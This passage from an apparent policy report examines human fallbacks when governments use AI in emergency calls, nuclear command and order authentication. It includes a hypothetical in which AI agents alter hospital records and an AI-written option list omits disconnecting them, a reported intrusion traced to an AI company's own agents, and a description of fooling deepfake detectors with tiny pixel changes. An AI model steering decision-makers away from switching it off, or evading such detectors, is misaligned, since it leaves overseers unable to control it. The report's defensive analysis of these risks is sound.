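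When people cannot handle the volume of work without AI, the agency can reduce the work, divide it so that people do only the critical part, or rebuild its staff. Until it has done one of these, it should record the function as an irreducible dependency, not as having a fallback.

### An example: emergency calls

Emergency call centres answer 911 in the United States, 999 in the United Kingdom and 112 across the European Union. Carey (2026) reports in *Survey* that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. That figure includes centres that have only looked at a product. Respondents wanted to start with transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

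AI already speaks to callers mostly on non-emergency lines. According to CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, an AI assistant was handling up to 40% of the calls to one Colorado centre's administrative lines by March 2025. Volusia County in Florida has used a voice agent called Ava since August 2025. News 6's *Volusia County's 911 center uses AI system to handle non-emergency calls* (2025) reports that the county gets about 1,000 non-emergency calls and 800 to 1,000 emergency calls a day. If Ava stopped working and dispatchers took every call, they could have roughly twice as many to answer as if they took only the emergencies.

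British police forces have a similar system for 101, their non-emergency number. The government announcement *AI to slash 101 wait times and free vital police time* says the system passes doubtful calls to the police and lets callers ask for a person, and that the 999 system has not changed. Ambulance services have gone a little further. London Ambulance Service (2025) has tried a tool in its 999 control room that transcribes and writes up telephone assessments. The Scottish Ambulance Service's *Emergency Call Artificial Intelligence Pilot Trial* concerns AI that would help call handlers judge how sick a patient is.

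In New Orleans, AI answers some 911 calls. A single crash there can produce 20 or more calls, says the city's 911 director, Karl Fasold, in WWL's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handled some 911 calls*. *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), a statement from OPCD, which runs the service, explains that the AI takes a call only if every operator is busy and the caller is within 200 metres of a crash already reported. The AI asks whether the call is about that crash, and any answer except "yes" returns the caller to the queue for a person.

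That default matters because the AI can receive calls about emergencies much worse than a crash. When a driver attacked a crowd on Bourbon Street on 1 January 2025, the AI answered the first two calls before passing them to a person. The centre classified the attack as a hit-and-run for about 20 seconds, according to Government Technology's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*. A human operator who heard that a truck had hit people might have made the same mistake. The centre corrected it quickly because a person was available to take the calls.

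Cyberattacks have shown that dispatchers can work without much of their technology. When an attack disabled computer-assisted dispatch in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, in January 2024, dispatchers wrote call details on paper and relayed them to crews by radio (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). So people can answer a call, find out where the caller is, choose a service and send it, but they lose the computer's help in ranking calls and tracking crews.

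Suffolk County, New York, had trouble handling its volume of calls with the same method. Two weeks after a cyberattack in September 2022, its police were still using pen and paper, and New York City's police were lending them five extra operators per shift, according to POLICE Magazine (2022). New York City could help because its own systems still worked. If an AI service failed at every centre that used it, neighbouring centres might have no operators to spare.

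Translation is harder, because most dispatchers can't do it themselves. For *LLMs in the Real World*, Court, Downing and Elsner (2026) visited a 911 centre in Ohio that had begun using AI to translate text messages in 55 languages. The Arabic system was set up for the formal written language, which people rarely use in texts. The Nepali system recognised only the Devanagari script, while most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters. The centre had no evaluation data from its supplier. Dispatchers saw both the original and the translation but typically could not read the original.

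Human approval is worth very little in that situation. A better fallback is the telephone interpreters the centre already uses for voice calls. The centre needed them for about 4,000 of its 670,000 calls in 2024, or 11 a day, so volume should not be a problem on an ordinary day. The danger is that a centre will end its contract with them to save money and lose its fallback. CISA reports that AI translation in New Orleans and elsewhere lets call-takers process calls 70% faster by removing the need for an outside translator.

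As a minimum service, an emergency call centre that has lost its AI could aim to keep to its usual answering time for emergencies, send the right service and reach an interpreter when needed. As a benchmark for speed, 22 member states reported an average answering time of 10 seconds or less, according to the European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(2024)575* (2024). Non-emergency callers could hear a recorded message and wait, staff could take notes by hand, and automatic quality checks could stop. The centre should be able to work this way for several weeks.

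It also needs a tolerance for wrong answers. The most dangerous error is to treat a life-threatening call as minor. In Seattle, software from the Danish company Corti listens to all 911 medical calls and has given dispatchers live prompts since December 2023. The fire department's medical director credited it with increasing the number of calls sent to a nurse line, although GeekWire notes that the size of the increase is disputed. FireRescue1 reports that once dispatchers have classed a call as less urgent, the city no longer tracks how long the patient waits for an ambulance. Seattle therefore couldn't tell whether the prompts were within a tolerance for error even if it had set one.

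| Step | What happens without AI | Suggested grade |
|---|---|---|
| Answering emergency calls | People answer them all, and repeat calls lengthen the queue | Kept fallback |
| Translating | Telephone interpreters take over | Kept fallback |
| Judging urgency | Dispatchers question the caller themselves | Kept fallback |
| Writing notes | Staff write them by hand | Human approval |
| Answering routine enquiries | Callers wait | Human approval at most |

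None of these steps normally requires excluding AI, because the AI is unlikely to be involved in causing emergencies such as heart attacks or house fires. It might be involved in a flood of fake calls in synthetic voices, but a centre that had kept its fallback could switch it off. Excluding AI from judgements of urgency could also cost lives. Danish research found that Corti's system detected cardiac arrest faster than human dispatchers, though with more false positives, according to The Seattle Times' *Seattle uses AI to help triage divert 911 medical calls* (2026). Because a missed cardiac arrest can kill and a false alarm usually just wastes an ambulance journey, a sensible rule would let the AI raise a call's priority but leave any decision to lower it to a person who has heard the caller.

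### Do the scores hide value judgements?

Critics can object that methods like these present political choices as technical results. A rival method from the Spanish bank Santander's AI lab shows how easily this can happen. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, score a job from 0 to 1 on four risks of automating it: losing unwritten knowledge, losing resilience, exposure to regulation and losing public trust. If automation would bring a large enough net benefit and every risk is below 0.70, the job goes to a final check:

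Score = 0.30 × knowledge + 0.25 × resilience + 0.30 × regulation + 0.15 × trust

A job that scores below 0.60 can go to the AI. At 0.60 or above, a person must supervise. Suppose a dispatcher's job has risks of 0.65 for knowledge, 0.69 for resilience, 0.30 for regulation and 0.60 for trust. The job scores 0.55, so the recommendation is to automate it. A government that cared more about resilience might raise the weight on resilience to 0.40 and lower the weight on regulation to 0.15. The score would then rise to 0.61 and the dispatcher would stay as a supervisor, although nothing about the job had changed. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues acknowledge that their weights "encode a governance choice".

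Mengesha and colleagues weight all scenarios equally but call this "a stance and not neutrality", because the choice of scenarios then determines how much each type of crisis counts. They point out that 12 of the 15 scenarios behind an older American list of capabilities were about terrorism, which skewed the list. In their own pilot, most priority rules produced nearly the same order, with coordination between institutions near the top. But under a rule that counted only decisive actions, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios, while containing AI models already in use ranked first with 32%.

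Unlike a total score, the five questions let a minister who dislikes the grade see which answer produced it. Someone still has to decide what counts as serious harm, and to whom. If the Ohio centre measured harm by the share of calls affected, it could ignore bad translations, because so few callers need an interpreter. But for someone texting in Arabic during a break-in, a bad translation could mean that no help comes. American law already settles part of this question by requiring emergency services to provide access in their own language to people with limited English.

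Officials make such judgements whether or not they use a scoring method. Seattle used its prompts without public disclosure or a formal review, according to GeekWire. Jevan Hutson, who directs a technology law clinic at the University of Washington, told reporters that the governance was "not matching the stakes", FireRescue1 reports. Somebody had to accept the risk of sending seriously ill callers to a nurse line. If the city had published an answer to the first question, the city council could have challenged that choice before the prompts went live.

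## Command authority: who gives the order

Presidents, ministers and generals hold command authority, and so does a duty engineer who may cut off a network in an emergency. A command decision has five steps, and AI can enter any of them:

1. Options: staff work out what the government could do. AI can write the list.
2. Recommendation: an adviser argues for one option. AI can rank the options and supply the argument.
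3. Choice: the person with authority picks one. AI in effect makes the choice if its plan goes ahead unless somebody objects in time.
4. Order: staff put the choice into words and send it. AI can draft the text.
5. Execution: people or machines carry out the order. AI can steer a weapon or change the settings on a network.

Officials mostly promise that a person will make the choice when AI is involved. Suppose the minister in the invented hospital case asks the AI service what the government could do. It lists three options: restore the prescription database from last night's copy, tell hospitals to check prescriptions by hand, or wait for more reports. All three are based on the assumption that a faulty update caused the losses, and none involves disconnecting the AI agents that had access to the records. The minister picks the first and signs the order. A person has made the choice, as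 promised, but the agents can still alter the restored records.

Human advisers can also steer a minister by leaving out the options they dislike. But a minister who suspects this can ask them what they rejected, and can question several of them separately. If AI wrote the list of options, perhaps nobody in the room has thought about the rejected ones. As a simple precaution, staff can write their own short list before they read the AI's. In any crisis that might involve AI, the list should include switching off the systems concerned.

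The wording of the order matters too. If the minister decides to disconnect the agents but an AI drafts an order that names only those that can edit records, those that can only copy records will stay connected.

### What governments have promised about nuclear weapons

Governments have made their clearest promises about nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use them.

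The promises differ in which steps they cover. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). The statement covers the decision but doesn't mention warning or advice. The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) adds that the agreement did not arise from fear that either country was about to hand control to AI.

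In August 2022, the United States, Britain and France made a wider promise to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Trump administration used similar words in May 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. "Informing" a decision should include the options and the recommendation, and probably early warning, which has a history of false alarms. But the promise is only to keep a human "in the loop", so an officer who reads an AI assessment and passes it on might satisfy it. The association finds no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks between the major nuclear powers on how to apply the principle.

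American law is narrower. Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", according to the text on AGORA, an online collection of AI laws. One safeguard is the principle that carrying out a presidential decision on nuclear use requires "positive human actions", so the section most clearly protects the execution of a decision. Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the section, explains in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications.

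Congress may go further. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act for 2027 that would ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would also require autonomous weapons to have human supervision, a way to intervene or stop them, and fail-safe manual control. Those requirements come closer to preserving a human fallback than anything in the nuclear promises. The Pentagon's existing directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has never had a clear definition.

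The committee did not restrict AI in nuclear targeting. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban it, and the text from her office (Gillibrand, 2026) classes any use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications as "high-consequence". *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) notes that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, while the full Senate had not yet passed its committee's version. No final act seems to have followed by early December.

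The newest promise is the least clearly defined. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. One version of his account, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This goes beyond the 2024 statement because it includes conventional weapons. But "involved" is weaker than "control", and Bessent did not define "major". Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how it will work.

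| Commitment | Status in early December 2026 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US-China statement, November 2024 | Political statement | AI in every step except the choice |
| Section 1638, US defence act for 2025 | Law, but only a statement of policy | AI in early warning and advice |
| US promise on "informing and executing", May 2026 | Stated policy | How much the human in the loop must do |
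| Senate committee draft, June 2026 | Not law | AI in warning, advice and nuclear targeting |
| Trump-Xi understanding, November 2026 | Known from US officials' accounts | What counts as "involved" and "major" |

A president could arguably keep every promise now in force while acting on an AI warning, choosing from a list of options an AI produced, and following an AI recommendation.

### Is approval an independent judgement?

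These promises assume that the person who decides will use their own judgement. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, could make that assumption false.

The largest experiment on this in a military setting dates from 2022, before language models were widely used. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with ten or seven seconds for each. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice and could then change their mind. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an algorithm, whether it had been extensively tested, and whether its advice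 was right.

People changed their answers more readily for an algorithm, especially one they believed to be well tested. Overreliance was most common among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew more. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, the public switched to a wrong answer on AI advice 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. Those shares include rounds with correct advice. For rounds with wrong advice, the adjusted estimates are 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

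The cadets also paid more attention to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when it was well tested and 4.6% when it was still under test, while the public barely distinguished between the two. Training may be part of the reason, though the study cannot prove it. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds. That figure is hard to interpret because it could reflect either distrust of the AI or confidence in one's first answer. Judging by the number of rounds, it may even include people who had agreed with the AI from the start.

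These results are encouraging for human approval, but command is a harder test. The participants could check the advice against a picture, whereas a minister cannot look up whether a list of options is complete. The participants also gave their own answer before seeing the advice, while an officer who approves an AI draft usually reads it first and may never form a separate view. An agency could have advisers write down their recommendation before they open the AI's, which would take a few minutes. The experiment doesn't show how much this helps, because nobody in it saw the advice first.

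It also could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The minister's failure to consider the missing option is such an error.

No published experiment seems to have tested serving officers or officials taking advice from a language model. The algorithm in the aircraft task gave only an identification, whereas a language model can also give reasons, answer objections and revise its argument. This might help a careful officer find a mistake, or it might persuade the officer to dismiss a sound doubt. Armed forces are adopting these systems without good evidence on which effect is larger.

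Better AI may not solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more of these errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. They also describe the opposite failure, in which the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes, under extreme stress, rejected the combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as a civilian aircraft and shot it down in 1988.

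Even an officer with excellent judgement cannot do the AI's work if it fails. With the US military's Maven Smart System, twenty people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand support staff in the Iraq war. Those twenty people can approve or reject what Maven produces, but they are too few to do the same work without it.

### What models recommend in simulated crises

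The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues is the newest large test of language models as nuclear advisers. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models answered each version of a scenario five times, with the options reordered each time, producing about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force.

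Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of responses recommended a nuclear threat or strike, and nearly all of these were threats. An official choosing a supplier could therefore unknowingly almost triple how often a leader received such a recommendation. Even with a single model, all five answers to the same prompt agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, so on most prompts an adviser who asked again could have received a different recommendation.

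The results also depended on the prompt. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models recommended them more often when the researchers added sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. Whoever writes the prompt therefore has some of the same influence over the recommendations as whoever writes the list.

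In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models led opposing states through a nuclear crisis over several turns. Threats provoked escalation more often than they made the other side yield. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models scaled back their violence under pressure but never made concessions or withdrew.

Neither study compared the models with people playing the same scenarios. The evidence that models are more aggressive than human experts comes mainly from a 2024 wargame, without nuclear options, about a crisis between the United States and China. According to *AI Arms and Influence*, the models in that wargame were significantly more aggressive than the national security experts and highly sensitive to framing. Those models are now several generations old.

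Another wargame from the same period ran five models through a simulated 14-day crisis with 27 possible actions, from negotiation to war. All five were prone to sudden escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) repeated that wargame with two simple changes to the set-up, which substantially reduced escalation. A government could presumably do the same. But if small changes can reduce escalation, a careless or hostile change could increase it, and the leader reading the model's advice might not notice.

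Simulated play has limits that better models won't remove. Nobody dies in a simulation, which affects the human experts as well as the models. The scenarios also have no established correct answers, so a high rate of nuclear threats is not necessarily a high rate of mistakes. Jensen and colleagues accept that different advice for different countries may be sound strategy. No wargame of this kind shows what a president would do with the advice after hearing from generals, diplomats and allies. The inconsistency is better established than the aggression, because it can be measured without deciding what the right answer is.

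### When an attack is faster than the decision

The best argument for giving AI a larger role is that people may be too slow. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to travel between continents, and one launched from a nearby submarine can arrive in less than fifteen minutes. A cyberattack can spread before anyone has read the first alert. If one side's AI can find targets and plan strikes in minutes, an opponent that insists on having people do this work may lose its forces before it can give them orders. American commanders reportedly used Maven this way in the war against Iran, getting information to senior officers in minutes rather than the hours or days it once took.

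Supporters can add that people aren't reliable under pressure. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* lists the attractions of AI for strategy: it takes in more data than people can, works faster and doesn't get frightened or angry. The Vincennes crew might not have shot down the airliner if they had trusted their machine. Keeping AI out of command means accepting that human control will sometimes lead to deaths.

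People can make the choice beforehand. For example, a minister can approve a rule that if a hospital system starts deleting records faster than a set rate, ordinary software will disconnect it at once. The software responds as fast as the attack, and a named person is responsible for the rule. But pre-authorised rules only cover cases that somebody foresaw. An attacker who learns the threshold could also trigger it deliberately to disconnect the hospital's system.

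Automatic defences can work in the same way if their scope is narrow. A system that blocks hostile traffic, or shoots at missiles about to hit a ship, does not need authority to strike back at the apparent attacker. The limits should cover where it operates, for how long and against what. Speed alone is a poor reason to trust such a system, because shooting down an airliner by mistake can't be undone the way blocking a connection can.

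Governments can also try to gain time, because leaders sometimes have to slow a crisis down until tempers cool, and fast advice makes that harder. Forces that can survive a first strike let a leader wait for better information instead of launching on a warning. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Such a channel helps only if someone on the other side answers and the caller believes them.

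Speed is a strong argument for letting AI systems give the order to block an attack that has already begun. It is a much weaker argument for letting them start a war or launch a nuclear weapon, because acting a few minutes sooner rarely justifies the risk of acting on a mistake.

### Civilian orders

Before anyone can give an order, people have to know who is entitled to give it. Under the Twenty-fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, the vice president becomes acting president if the vice president and a majority of the cabinet declare in writing that the president cannot do the job. Even human institutions can get this wrong. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig told reporters "I am in control here", although three people were ahead of him in the line of succession.

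AI could make that confusion worse. If a system that tracks senior officials wrongly listed the vice president as unreachable, staff might take orders from the wrong person. A misleading summary of medical reports could bias a decision about whether the president is unfit. Excluding AI from succession would create almost no difficulty, since the list of successors is short enough to print and a few people can make the phone calls.

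Orders to contain an AI are harder. Under Gruetzemacher's framework, officials might have to shut down a data centre, a cloud region or the power supply of a wide area. They would have little time to work out options, and the AI tools that usually help them might be involved in the crisis. People can write and rehearse the options in advance, listing the hospitals and other services that each one would cut off. The order also needs to name a deputy and set an end date or a condition for lifting it, because the officials who gave it may be unable to reach each other once the network is down.

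The most awkward order is to switch off an AI system the government itself uses. The official with the power to give that order may run the department that depends on the system, and would then have a strong reason to wait for proof. But proof can take too long. OpenAI needed four days to trace the July 2026 intrusion to its own agents.

The White House requires suppliers to get permission before switching off or altering military AI. An official who can give that permission therefore needs to be on duty at all hours. Otherwise, when a supplier's engineers notice a dangerous fault, the rule keeps the faulty system running.

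A sensible arrangement would let any one of several named officials order a temporary shutdown on suspicion, but require two officials to order a restart. At least one of the named officials would be outside the department that uses the system. An attacker could exploit this arrangement by spreading a convincing rumour that makes a government switch off a system it needs, though a rehearsed fallback limits the damage.

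### Which grade each step supports

The right grade depends on the step and the decision. Evacuating a town during a flood is a serious decision, but the AI that helps plan the evacuation is unlikely to have caused the flood. Decisions to use nuclear weapons and orders against an AI system meet the test for exclusion, because a mistake could do irreversible harm and a faulty or compromised AI could cause it.

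| Step | Most serious emergencies | Nuclear use, or orders to contain or switch off an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Kept fallback: staff write a short list before reading the AI's | Exclusion: people write and test the options in advance |
| Recommendation | Kept fallback: advisers record their own view first | Exclusion |
| Choice | Exclusion: a named person chooses, or has approved a fixed rule beforehand | Exclusion: a named person chooses |
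| Order | Kept fallback: AI may draft, and staff keep printed templates | Exclusion: short standard wording |
| Execution | Kept fallback: operators can stop the system and take manual control | Exclusion: people act, using ordinary software and physical switches |

The right-hand column is stricter than any promise a nuclear-armed state has made. It is also fairly easy to follow for the last three steps, which need only a few people. Preparing options and recommendations takes more staff, who need to know what is happening before they can propose anything. If all their information about the crisis comes from AI, their advice will not be independent of AI, even if they write the recommendation without it.

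## Authentication: proving that people and orders are real

The person who has to carry out an order often can't see who gave it. Suppose the minister in the hospital case rings a data centre at night and tells the engineer on duty to disconnect the AI agents in hall 4. The engineer has to establish whether the caller is the minister, whether the minister issued this order, and whether anyone altered it on the way.

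Confirming that an order came from the minister's email account does not prove that the minister sent it or that its text is unchanged. An assistant, human or AI, could have used the account to send an order the minister never saw. An intruder on the network could also change "hall 4" to "hall 7" in an order the minister did give. Whether the minister is entitled to give the order is a separate matter of command authority.

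Before AI could copy voices, listeners could answer the first question well enough by recognizing the caller's voice on the telephone, and they tended to take the other two answers for granted.

### What imitation has done to voices and faces

In mid-June 2025, someone opened an account on the messaging app Signal in the name of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them, according to the State Department cable in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. Fortune (2025) dates the cable to 3 July, so American embassies received the warning more than two weeks after the account appeared.

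Impostors had been posing as senior American officials since at least 2023. According to the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), the impostor usually talks briefly about a subject the target knows well and almost immediately suggests moving to an encrypted app. The impostor then asks for a login code, a copy of a passport, a bank transfer or an introduction to a colleague. An introduction is especially useful because the next target hears from someone they really know.

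Fraudsters in Singapore have gone beyond voicemail and faked a video meeting. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) describes a man who received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the Secretary to the Cabinet, then an email with a letter of guarantee bearing the prime minister's signature. He then joined a Zoom meeting with what looked like Prime Minister Lawrence Wong and other officials. The participants also appeared to include the president and foreign dignitaries, according to Beltran (2026) in *Southeast Asia’s scammers’ new disguise?*. All of them were deepfakes, meaning AI imitations of real people. The man transferred at least S$4.9 million (US$3.8 million) and discovered the fraud only when he contacted the real Secretary to the Cabinet. The email address was a better clue than the faces,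 because it belonged to a Proton account rather than a government one.

Officials can be the targets too. In October 2026 Mexican authorities broke up an alleged extortion ring that imitated the voices of Supreme Court justices, governors and mayors, according to Update Me's *Detienen a familia que usaba IA para suplantar funcionarios y extorsionar* (2026). Diario Amanecer's *Caen cinco por presunta red de extorsión que usaba IA* (2026) reports that the callers asked politicians, officials and businesspeople for money, jobs and contracts. That same month American police described a scam that used a sheriff's cloned voice, according to Cole's *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice* (2026).

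Nearly all the known cases concern money or access to accounts. *CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) mentions one exception, a 2022 video in which a fake Volodymyr Zelenskyy told Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms. It was crude and seems to have fooled hardly anyone. Apparently no government is publicly known to have obeyed a forged order in a crisis, but the tools for forging one are now cheap.

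### How well people and detectors spot fakes

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports the largest listening study of AI voices so far, an online game in which 1,768 people judged whether clips were real or came from one of 138 speech generators. They recognised 71.2% of the fakes but only 64.1% of the real recordings, compared with 72.7% of real recordings in a 2021 version of the game. Fakes from commercial services were the hardest to recognise, at 61.3%.

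Listeners therefore accepted about 39% of the commercial fakes and rejected about 36% of the genuine recordings. For the engineer, wrongly rejecting the minister's voice could be as serious as believing an impostor, because the agents would stay connected. The listeners were volunteers who heard single clips without context, and at least some of the genuine recordings were new in 2026, which may explain part of the fall since 2021.

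Knowing a boss's voice well may not help an officer detect a clone of it. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants heard the cloned voice of a professor they knew and judged it correctly only 37% of the time. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes another experiment, in which listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person around 80% of the time.

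Automated detectors do better on familiar material. The one Müller and Choong used for comparison was right 94.5% of the time, but only 83.7% of the time on speech from generators built like language models. Even 94.5% is too low for screening calls. If 10 of every 10,000 calls to an agency were fake, and the detector were equally accurate on real and fake calls, it would catch about 9 fakes and flag about 550 genuine calls. Only about one alarm in sixty would be right, so officers would soon learn to ignore the detector.

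Detectors also go out of date. They learn the traces that existing generators leave, and a new generator may leave different ones. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that on deepfakes shared on social media in 2024, no commercial detector reached 90% accuracy, and freely available ones lost roughly half their measured performance. It proposes retraining detectors continually. An agency would have to keep doing this throughout the crisis, against an attacker who can choose the newest generator.

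Attackers can also alter videos to fool detectors. Cakiroglu and colleagues tested published detectors on 10,800 generated videos of invented politicians and 2,632 real political clips. At their settings, the detectors should have wrongly flagged 5% of real clips, but they flagged 10.6% to 15.1%. The team then altered each pixel by at most one step on its 256-step brightness scale, which viewers would hardly notice. This hid nearly every fake from detectors not built to resist such attacks, and a similar change to real clips made four detectors flag nearly all of them. The team's own detector, trained against these attacks, did much better, but it still missed 33% of fakes after alterations of up to two steps.

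A detector is a trained model, often run on a cloud service, so it can fail at the same time as the agency's other AI. It can reasonably serve as an extra alarm, but an engineer should never accept an order because the detector passed it.

### Methods that need no AI

The alternatives test whether the caller knows a secret, answers a particular telephone or holds a particular device, and do not rely on how the caller looks or sounds.

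The simplest method is a **shared code word**. Two people agree on a random word in person, and whoever receives a call asks for it. In 2024, an executive at Ferrari stopped a voice-clone attack by improvising a question that only the real person could answer, according to ITPro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones*. A random word is safer than a personal question because AI can search years of emails and interviews for personal details. Anyone who overhears the word can reuse it, so a numbered list of words is better. The person receiving the call asks for word 14, for example, and both people then cross it out.

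**Sealed codes** extend this to people who have never met. An office prints matching codes, seals them in opaque envelopes and delivers them by hand. The sender opens one envelope and includes the code in the order. The receiver opens the matching envelope and compares the two codes. If a seal is already broken, staff know that somebody may have read the code early. American missile crews have long checked launch orders this way.

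A **call-back** takes a few minutes. The engineer writes down the order, hangs up, finds the minister's number in a printed directory and calls it. The minister must then state the order unprompted so the engineer can compare the two versions. The number must not come from the caller, because fraudsters can supply a second voice as easily as the first. IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as a Bank CEO and Cloned a Lawyer's Voice* (2026) reports that a fake chief executive on WhatsApp and a lawyer's cloned voice helped scammers obtain $108 million from the bank Fideuram. A call-back can also fail if an attacker has taken over the minister's number or the network is down.

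Under the **two-person rule**, nobody can complete a dangerous action alone. Each person has a separate code or key, and each checks the order before using it. The rule protects against a single thief or mistake, but it is much less effective if the second person trusts the first without checking, or if both rely on the same false report.

A **digital signature** suits written orders. The minister carries a hardware key, a small device that stores a secret number, called the private key, and never releases it. The device combines the private key with the text of the order to produce a signature, which anyone with the matching public key can check. If even one character of the order changes, the check fails. The order also needs a date and a serial number, or an attacker could resend an old order. The engineer can check signatures without a network if the data centre has already stored the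 public keys.

### A worked challenge and response

A challenge-response check combines the secret, the order and the moment in one calculation. Suppose the minister and the data centre each have a small device holding the same secret key, which staff loaded in person.

1. The minister sends the order "disconnect hall 4".
2. The engineer's device picks a fresh random number, the challenge, and the engineer sends it to the minister.
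3. The minister's device computes a reply from the key, the challenge and the order text.
4. The engineer's device repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and the order as it arrived.
5. The engineer obeys only if the two results match.

A toy version needs only a pocket calculator. Let the key be 6,151, and let a printed list number the order for hall 4 as 214 and the one for hall 7 as 217. The rule is to add the challenge to the order number, multiply by the key and keep the last four digits. With a challenge of 3,908:

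(3,908 + 214) × 6,151 = 25,354,422, so the reply is 4422.

If an intruder has changed the order to 217, the engineer calculates 25,372,875 and expects the reply 2875. The engineer receives 4422 instead and refuses the order. Recording the reply doesn't help the intruder either, because the challenge changes. If the next day's challenge is 7,260, the correct reply for hall 4 is 2574.

This toy rule is too weak to use, because an eavesdropper could narrow the key down to two possibilities (1,151 and 6,151) after one exchange. Real devices use a standard function such as HMAC, with a key that is too long to guess and that no known method can recover from the replies. The calculation is still fixed arithmetic, so it counts as AI-free.

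A match shows that somebody with the key approved this text after the engineer sent the challenge. It can't settle a later dispute about who approved it, because the data centre has the same key and could have computed the reply. A digital signature is better evidence because only the minister's device holds the private key. Such evidence matters more now that people can dismiss real recordings as fakes. Cakiroglu and colleagues recall that in 2025 the US president called a White House video AI-generated after his staff had said it was real.

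None of this proves that the minister acted freely, or acted at all.

| What has gone wrong | What an attacker can still do | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| A thief has the key | Approve any order until someone cancels the key | A PIN, prompt reporting, and a cancellation list that works without a network |
| Someone is threatening the official | Obtain a genuine approval for an unwanted order | A second approver in another place, or an alternative PIN that silently raises an alarm |
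| Malicious software controls the device | Show one order on the screen and approve another | A separate device with its own screen, and reading the order back over another line |

AI agents make the last problem more likely. An agent that can operate the minister's computer could use a key plugged into it, unless the key requires someone to press a physical button. Signatures also rely on mathematical problems that, as far as is known, nobody can solve quickly. If somebody found a quick way to solve one, every key that relies on it would become useless at once. This risk is a good reason to keep some envelopes as well.

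### How a genuine channel carried a false alert

On 13 January 2018 a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency management agency started a missile drill without telling the warning staff, and played them a recorded script. Civil Beat (2018) reports that most of the workers understood it was an exercise. One did not, and at 8:07 a.m. he sent mobile phones and broadcasters across the state a real alert warning of an incoming ballistic missile.

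The alert would have passed every identity check, because a real employee sent it through the official system and nobody altered the text. The agency confirmed there had been no hack. The agency still took 13 minutes to tell the public on social media that the alarm was false, and 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert system, according to the *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American communications regulator.

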